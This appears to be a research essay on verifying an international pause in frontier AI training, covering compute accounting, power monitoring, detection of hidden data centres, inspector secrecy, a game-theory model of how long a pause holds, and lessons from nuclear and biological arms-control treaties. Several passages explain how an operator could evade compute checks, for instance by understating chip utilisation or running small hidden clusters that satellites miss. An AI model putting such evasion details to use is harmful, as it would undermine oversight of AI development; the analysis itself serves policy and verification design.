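Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have adapted the software to the chips.

Suppose inspectors assume a utilisation of 20% and calculate that the logged work took 70 million chip-hours, leaving only 2 million unexplained. If the operator achieved 22%, the same work took less than 64 million chip-hours, leaving more than 8 million for other work. That would be enough to reach MIRI's cap about 30 times.

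Inspectors could instead assume a very high utilisation, but then an honest operator with inefficient software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators become more efficient. Power readings would also narrow the uncertainty, especially if inspectors ran the declared work on similar chips and compared the patterns. Even so, a small amount of undeclared computing would matter under a cap as low as MIRI's, and Baker and colleagues concede that external devices are best suited to agreements in which it would not matter much.

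If everything matched, inspectors could conclude that the data centre had probably not done any large-scale training. If anything didn't match, they could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or require the operator to pause the cluster.

As of 2026, nobody had shown that such checks could confirm that chips were being used only for inference when the operator was determined to defeat them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, found that software could identify training in data centres with cooperative operators, but that the software's robustness against deliberate evasion "remains undemonstrated". The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues six months later are a useful first test of power monitoring. Governments would need to see the full set of checks work on real hardware against skilled attackers before relying on it.

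If inspectors still could not be sure, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this as reliable. Governments could therefore stop training in known data centres without using any of the newer technology, which they need mainly so that people can keep using AI during a pause.

### Finding undeclared data centres

None of these checks would help with a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. To find one, they could start with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it searched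 only for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres are much harder to recognise. The last two columns of the table below use the same chip speed as MIRI's estimates.

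| H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach MIRI's cap | Time to reach 500 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | Just over a day | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 160 years |

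*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The paper warns that this figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images. In that analysis, a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

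Electricity records would help too, but many other businesses use a lot of power around the clock. A steady demand of 10 MW could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A data centre using 0.1 MW would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

*How to Catch a GPU* says that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively hid its data centres, although hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. The covert project in AI 2040 is larger, at 500,000. A large hidden site would need builders, electricians and equipment suppliers, any of whom might talk to an intelligence agency or claim a reward.

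At present, satellites would probably miss a small breach of MIRI's cap but could well find a site big enough to far exceed the cap within two years. Detection will get harder as algorithms improve. At the usual estimate of 3× a year, in five years about 40 H100s could do in 19 months what 10,000 can do in that time today. None of the physical methods in *How to Catch a GPU* could reliably find 40 chips.

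Inspectors would then have to rely on preventing anyone from acquiring hidden chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, as both MIRI and Plan A propose, inspectors would only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would gradually wear out, so a thorough search at the start would be more useful than the same search later.

### What is ready and what is missing

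The UN Scientific Advisory Board says it is or will soon be possible to verify how much compute a country has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training and inference. Inspectors' confidence would depend on the method and on how much the operator cooperates.

| Method | State of development | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, site visits, cameras, satellite images and interviews | Possible now | Access to sites, records and staff |
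| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | Possible now | Nothing technical, but it stops all use of the chips |
| Power monitoring | Simulations and measurements on an H200 | Tests in real data centres against determined operators |
| Re-running random samples | Limited experiments | Trusted computers and better ways to spot fabricated records |
| Network taps on links between individual chips | Proposed designs | Redesigned connections between chips |
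| Chips that certify their own work | Early versions on sale | Much stronger security and the replacement of older chips |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could start with the simpler methods. Inspectors would work alongside staff in companies and data centres, question them and examine equipment, while AI agents searched the companies' data. According to the article, this could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a large run at a known site, but the approach would give inspectors access to a lot of sensitive information, and it would not find hidden data centres.

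The earlier estimates of how long the more advanced methods would take to develop range from one or two years to five, and some experts doubt that verification can be built into chips at all. The disagreement is probably partly about what has to be ready. A power meter is much simpler than a chip that a rival government would trust, and five years might be realistic for a chip that skilled attackers could not defeat.

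Cost also depends on how precise the checks have to be. Putting a sensor on every AI chip would require millions of devices. One sensor for each rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Funders have so far spent little on hardware for checking compliance. In 2024 they granted $4.1 million, about the price of 137 H100s, for research on secure devices that would sit next to AI chips and check how people used them. In 2025 a funder announced a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms, including some for other purposes. Baker and colleagues recommend that researchers develop the technology and try it in pilot programmes, then invite the world's best attackers to break it, and only then begin large-scale manufacture. Harack and colleagues think that research in the near future could reduce the cost and the security concerns. More money might therefore shorten the estimated development times,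 but pilots and security testing would still take time.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Giving inspectors more access increases what they could steal. A data centre holds model weights, unpublished algorithms and customers' private messages. If an inspector copied the weights for a rival government, that government could catch up at once. Data centre locations are less sensitive. Disclosing them might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

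Better security can also make verification harder. Encryption protects a model from thieves but may stop a network tap from working, and an AI company that keeps out foreign hackers also keeps out intelligence agencies looking for violations.

Baker and colleagues propose testing sensitive records in a trusted cluster that both sides would control. The inspecting side would provide and run the computers, so that it could trust the results. The operator would control the surrounding room and everything that left it, releasing only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail".

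This would protect model weights better than algorithms. If the cluster could leak no more than 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years, while a one-page description of an algorithm might take less than a minute. Plan A would avoid much of this problem by making companies publish their algorithms, but a government that wanted to keep its algorithms secret would need a much stricter limit.

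Another remedy is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program that both have approved. In principle, neither party sees the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Confidential Computing would be convenient for inspectors, but its security depends on the chips, which have a poor security record.

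A zero-knowledge proof offers stronger protection. It proves mathematically that a calculation followed agreed rules, without revealing the calculation's contents. Such proofs currently require a great deal of computing power, and in one test on tiny models, producing one took over a million times as long as the original calculation. Random sampling might still make them practical. If a proof takes a million times as much computing power as the calculation it checks, proving one calculation in every billion would use about 0.1% of a data centre's computing power. However, proofs for long conversations may require much more, and engineers' errors in setting up a proof could let someone prove a false statement.

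Governments would also have to decide who examines the data. Human inspectors can follow up an unexpected result, but they might remember secrets. A fixed computer program would reveal less, but its designers would have to anticipate every kind of violation. AI auditors might be able to investigate freely, and an operator could wipe their memory afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

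Monitoring devices create a similar problem because someone could rig them to spy on the data centre or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, public designs and keep the devices off the internet. The operator could take apart a random sample to check that the devices contained nothing else. Public designs would help experts find weaknesses, but they would also help a cheater, so governments might keep some of the tests secret.

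Countries may be more willing to admit inspectors from a neutral organisation than from a rival. But such an organisation would take time to set up, and it would not have the intelligence services of a major power. As a compromise, each government could run its own verification office but hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

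## A game-theory model of how long a pause can hold

A government that discovers a breach also needs time to respond before the breach becomes decisive. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time it would have in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026. In the main example, two countries would be willing to keep up a pause for 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

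A late response may be useless in a race to AGI. A country hit by a nuclear attack may still be able to strike back, and that prospect deters attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that nothing similar would deter a country from reaching AGI first, because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain. If that is right, the rival has to act before the other country reaches AGI.

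### How a follower catches a halted leader

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. When the pause begins, the leader's AI has just become able to automate the engineering work of AI development. Capability runs from 0, the leader's level at that point, to 1, the level at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

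The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the answers of American models. In the game-theory model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap every month, so it helps less as the follower catches up.

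If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy each month and slows down. In a simplified version where the follower's own research has a constant speed a, the initial gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches up after:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower kept its original speed, it would close the gap in G / (a + δG) months, which is the six-month lead. Dividing the actual catch-up time by this lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. When diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, u is 3.9 and the ratio is 2, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. With only its own research, it would need about 29 months.

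The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time both come from AI Futures Project's judgements that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The lead is easier to check. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, although the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion. Gan infers from the two judgements that it is 81%, using a fuller model in which research speeds up. In the simplified version, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

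### The four payoffs

Each of the two countries can pause or secretly advance. Gan gives a country 1 point for surviving and 4 for strategic control, which they share equally unless one breaks out. A catastrophe wipes out all of these points. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
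|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

To escape this, the leader can propose an agreement with a certain level of monitoring. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring and then decide whether to comply. If one cheats and the monitoring reveals it in time, the other can resume development, and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to resume is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

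### What monitoring must achieve, and what countries will pay for it

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater gets 3.2 if there is no finding in time and 1.0 if there is one, so complying is at least as good as cheating when:

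3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

The cost of monitoring does not appear here, because a country pays it whether or not it cheats. It matters when countries decide whether to join. Each pays 27m, so cooperation is worth 2.5 − 27m, and a country will join only if this is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. That gives the participation condition:

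m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556

The agreement can work only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and the two limits meet when 0.383 / w = 0.0556, which gives a window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter cheating, but neither would think the agreement worth the monitoring it requires.

### Why a 32% chance of detection can be enough

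With a 12-month window, a detection rate of only 0.0319 findings a month is enough to deter the follower. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a secret programme and would have a 32% chance of exposing it within the window. If the follower tried to break out anyway, it would succeed about 68% of the time.

Cheating is not worthwhile at these odds because the follower has a lot to lose. A 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 are together worth 2.5, the same as cooperation. Deterrence here means only that a government weighing the odds as Gan does would gain nothing by cheating. A government that enjoyed risk or overestimated the value of winning might still try, and would probably succeed.

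Governments may therefore want much better odds. To limit a breakout's chance of success to 10%, they would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A breakout at the start of the pause would still have a 51% chance of success even with the most monitoring they would be willing to buy.

It is also unclear whether inspectors could achieve 32%. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. The highest rate used above to illustrate how long Plan A's covert project might stay hidden was a 20% chance of detection per year, and that would not deter the follower even on the first day.

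### How the window shrinks

Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips during the pause and that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the potential speed of a secret programme doubles every year. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that cheats later needs less time to close it.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
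|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, the countries would get a payoff of 0.70 from an adequately monitored pause and 1.0 from a race, so they would rather race.

An inspection rule that is good enough at first can therefore fail later. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any secret programme within a year. If the follower starts one at month 12 and the inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

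Other assumptions move the date considerably:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader takes one month to resume development | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
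| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the window the countries need to 3.45 months. Cooperation then lasts for nearly all of the pause, which in this example is due to end after 36 months. In the last few months, a secret programme would not have time to catch up before the leader resumed development on schedule. Doubling the cost raises the necessary window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start.

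Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. In the main example, the follower does less safety research than the leader. If the agreement makes the follower match the leader, the risk of catastrophe under cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%, and the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Countries then have less reason to cheat and are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The date would still improve as long as verifying the safety research added less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

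The delay before the leader resumes matters because governments rarely act at once. They would have to confirm the finding, decide what to do and restart programmes that had been idle for a year or more. Even a two-month delay, which would be quick, would shorten the agreement by eight months.

A treaty could also make the agreement last longer by limiting chips, as MIRI's draft would allow and a hardwired pause would require. But better algorithms can shorten the agreement just as more chips do. If researchers kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three a year, the effect would be the same as compute doubling every 7.6 months, even if nobody installed another chip. If compute and algorithms both kept improving at their usual rates, the result would be close to the table's row for compute doubling every three months, in which the agreement lasts 10.9 months.

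### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. If governments valued control at 8 instead of 4, cooperation would be possible only through about month 11 under the same formulas.

The incentive to cheat could disappear if countries believed the risk of catastrophe was higher. A breakout is worth 3.2 because the country that attempts it expects only a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it expected a 34% chance, a breakout would be worth no more than cooperation. The countries would then be in a trust dilemma, in which they might still want monitoring to reassure each other but would not need to deter cheating. Persuading governments that a secret project could easily end in disaster might therefore do more for an agreement than better inspections.

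A higher risk of catastrophe does not always make a pause easier to sustain. The 10%, 20% and 40% above are the risks governments believe they face. Gan also simulates the risks directly, and there a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking out. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the leader's threat to become believable, and cooperation would then be possible until month 10.4. The model does not cover how the countries would get through the first six months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but countries gain so little from a pause that they would stop paying for the monitoring almost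 immediately.

Catching up might also not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader. But it then has nothing left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. Even if the leader waited until the pause ended after three years, it would be the first to surpass human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance to sabotage the leader's data centres.

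Gan derives the follower's window from the simulation but assumes the leader's stays at 12 months. The leader could cheat too, and growing compute would help it just as it helps the follower. If a secret programme by the leader became decisive once it had made as much progress as the leader would make in its first 12 months at full speed, the follower's time to respond would shrink faster than the leader's, and cooperation would end at month 12.4.

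The model's cost of monitoring covers money and other resources, but not the secrets that a country might lose by admitting inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this risk is a main reason why arms control is rare. If the loss of secrets grew with the amount of monitoring and raised its total cost by more than about 74%, the agreement could never start. Given what inspectors could steal from a data centre, a loss of this size seems possible. The model also leaves out false alarms, which might lead a real government to resume development.

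Meeting both conditions does not guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to race, racing is still the best response, even with monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two companies continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of safety, and it would end both companies' profits. The companies can either race or slow down. Only racing is stable when the risk is low and only slowing down when it is high, while in between either can occur. The companies have no treaty and slow down only because each fears disaster and can see what the other is doing. If they can hide new capabilities for a while, slowing down becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results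 might also apply to the United States and China.

### Rivals of equal strength

A follower that depends less on copying is harder to hold back, because its progress does not slow as it catches up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could never start at the usual monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

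If the two countries are also equal in capability, a cheater takes the lead immediately. No response could be quick enough to prevent that, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan measures a decisive lead by how long it would take to make that much progress at full speed, beginning at the start of the scale.

| Lead that makes a breakout decisive | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
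|---|---|
| 6 months | Never possible |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

A clear lead gives the leading country more time to respond, but it may give the follower less reason to cooperate. If the leader could expect 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60%, it would end at month 2.9. An agreement is easiest when one country is well behind but would still do about as well as its rival in a race. That combination is unlikely, and Gan does not model how the size of the lead relates to the likely result of a race.

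### A five-year pause

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A's five-year pause. With the main example's numbers, the pause would fail the test after less than a third of that time. The equations give a window of about 3.5 months after three years, two months after four and just over one month after five. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last about three years. For it to last almost five, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the main example.

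The comparison is rough, because Plan A differs from the model in several ways. The most useful difference is that Plan A punishes cheating more harshly. In the model, a country caught cheating only has to race, which gives it a payoff of 1.0, whereas under Plan A it would expect to lose nearly all its compute. If that reduced its payoff to zero, a window of 4.4 months would be enough, and cooperation could last for about 30 months. This assumes that the other country would destroy the cheater's data centres, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

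Open research would probably work against Plan A here, because it would let Chinese companies catch up with American ones before the pause began. By 2035 the two countries might resemble the equal rivals described above, and each would then depend on a small lead not being decisive. On the other hand, Plan A expects better verification by then, which might make monitoring far cheaper. Whether the pause could last five years depends largely on how much the cost of monitoring falls.

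If the agreement ended early, the countries would race with all the compute that had built up. Compute that doubles every six months grows eightfold in 18 months and about a thousandfold in five years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the harm this does depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an ordinary race was almost certain to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the accumulated chips could create an explosive race that the countries would otherwise have avoided.

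*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the collapse of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project. In Gan's model the two risks are closely connected. The agreement ends when deterring covert projects becomes so burdensome that the countries prefer to race, even if neither has cheated.

A shorter pause might still greatly reduce the risk. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% after a 12-month pause by both countries, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. Most of the benefit comes in the first two years. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%. The results also depend on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody knows.

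Governments could agree to a series of shorter pauses and check before each one whether the window was still long enough. Gan has not modelled this, but thinks repeated renewal could make cooperation easier because a country that cheated would lose the benefit of future agreements. Renewal would also give each country regular opportunities to leave.

### Why a pause at a higher capability leaves less time

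So far the response window has been the time a follower needs to reach the leader's frozen frontier. A secret programme could also go past the frontier and build something dangerous. The time this takes, often called the breakout time, depends on how capable AI is when development stops.

AI systems help with AI research, so progress speeds up as they improve. In Gan's model, the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If the countries paused at the bottom, a country that secretly resumed at full speed would need 18 months to reach the top. If they paused halfway, it would need three months, and after two more years of growth in compute it would need less than one month.

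Part of this difference comes from having more compute later on, but capability matters even if compute does not change. By the same equations, a covert project with its compute fixed at 1% of the research compute that the leader has at the start would take about 26 years to go from the bottom of the scale to the top, but only about six years if it started from the middle.

Pausing at a given level of AI can therefore be dangerous even if models at that level are safe to use. Governments that consider only whether today's AI could cause a disaster might set the limit just below the dangerous level, where a cheater would need the least progress to reach it. It would be safer to decide how much warning they need and set the limit low enough to provide it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic. It allowed Iran to enrich some uranium but was meant to keep the country at least a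 year away from having enough for a bomb.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips, weaker models or both. They would also have to tighten the limits whenever someone published a better training method. Such limits would be harder to negotiate than fixed ones, because the parties would have to agree on a forecast of how quickly a determined cheater could make progress. The forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so a target of one year might provide only four months. A government that needs a year to respond should probably aim for about three years.

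If AI can already automate AI research, limiting chips may not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that breakout times could then be very short even with little compute, and that countries might have to delete their best systems and go back to weaker ones. It adds that verifying the deletion looks difficult. A copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives, so a country could keep one without the buildings, power lines or staff that might reveal a hidden data centre. Governments also could not roll back capability below that of the best models whose weights are already public.

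Stopping early also has a drawback, since safety researchers would get less help from AI. They would get the most help at the capability level where Plan A pauses, but a cheater would also need the least time to reach superintelligence from there.

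## What earlier moratoria and arms treaties show

Gan's model assumes that governments weigh the odds and respond promptly when a rival cheats. Four earlier agreements had less orderly histories. They halted nuclear tests, limited nuclear missiles, banned biological weapons and paused some genetic engineering experiments. The shortest lasted seven months and the longest is still in force.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

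From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how public fear of the fallout led to a halt. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the meeting ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, then stopped around 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban opened.

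Nobody built the control posts, so each country relied on its own instruments. There is no clear evidence that anyone tested in secret. The halt ended on 1 September 1961, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev openly resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks. Because the moratorium covered only explosions, both sides had been free to design new weapons and prepare to test them.

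The halt in nuclear testing lasted 34 months, but the United States and the Soviet Union soon made up the missing tests. At the average rate of 1953–58, they and Britain would have carried out about 160 tests between November 1958 and the end of 1962. The two superpowers alone carried out more than 200, all in the last 16 months of that period. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests. Weapons designers did lose time during the halt, and in 1959 Time magazine reported that it was seriously hindering American research on compact weapons. But an AI moratorium that let companies keep installing chips could end in a similar burst of activity.

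The talks on a permanent ban failed mainly over underground tests, because their seismic signals could be mistaken for those of earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, or 20 a year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections, withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, and a year later again offered two or three. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven, according to the official history of the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. That left a gap of only two or three inspections a year, although the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

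The nuclear test ban treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could rely on its own monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because it allowed testing to continue underground. Even this partial ban was awkward to enforce. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have breached the treaty, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that both superpowers avoided criticising each other in public over the leaks.

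Governments would make a similar compromise over AI if they banned large training runs but allowed small experiments. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, accepted that a nuclear test ban carried some risk of undetected cheating, but thought having no ban would be more dangerous.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors is an example of what *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes as the main obstacle to arms control. A country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere, but those inspectors may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

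In their model, one country might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes it if it does not. Success is worth G to the cheater, the attempt costs k, and S is the most that the other country can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the lower value of future payoffs, the country will comply if:

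[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If the programme has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of exposing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of exposure rises to 88%. If monitoring with more than a 50% chance of exposing the programme would reveal too many military secrets, the countries could reach an agreement in the slower case but not in the faster one. Better algorithms would move AI towards the faster case by speeding up secret projects.

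Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. The powers failed to limit air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories and stocks, but Britain refused to admit them for fear of revealing how poorly prepared it was.

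A government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared they might help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Similarly, a government that kept inspectors out of an AI data centre might be hiding a training run, or only protecting military work on the same chips.

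Better technology can ease the trade-off. Talks on limiting long-range missiles failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Besides secrecy, another obstacle is that governments want different things from an agreement, which no inspection method would change. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments also use arms control to gain an advantage over their rivals. The country that leads in AI might want an agreement that preserves its lead, while the follower wants time to catch up.

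### The INF and START treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can design inspections that both sides accept. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because they moved on trucks. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret American technology.

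The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty succeeded while giving inspectors narrower access. The Americans developed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the checks under INF and two later treaties on long-range weapons, START I and New START. Each country declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to count and measure a sample of them. The treaties allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year. Under INF and START I, teams of 30 also lived beside a few missile plants and checked every departing object large enough to hold a banned missile. Under New START, inspectors counted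 warheads through soft covers that hid their design.

There has been only one accusation of a serious secret violation across the three treaties. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by INF, which had taken effect 26 years earlier. The United States withdrew from INF in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. New START ended in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

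The INF Treaty therefore kept a class of weapons out of both arsenals for about 25 years, far longer than any AI scenario requires. But the United States took five years to withdraw after accusing Russia of a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that this reluctance is typical, because the United States tends to protect an agreement even after its adversaries have stopped complying. In Gan's main example, a government has at most 12 months to respond.

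Missiles are also easier to control than AI. They have little commercial use, take years to develop and need flight tests that radar can detect. Guards can stop a missile from leaving a factory, but an AI model can be copied over a network, so the closest AI equivalent to a missile is the chip.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The convention has 189 members and no end date. Finke reports that no member has ever used the withdrawal clause.

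The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

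The convention therefore did not delay the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so for about two decades it was the only superpower that complied. The convention may have discouraged other countries, but it is hard to know how many would otherwise have built such weapons.

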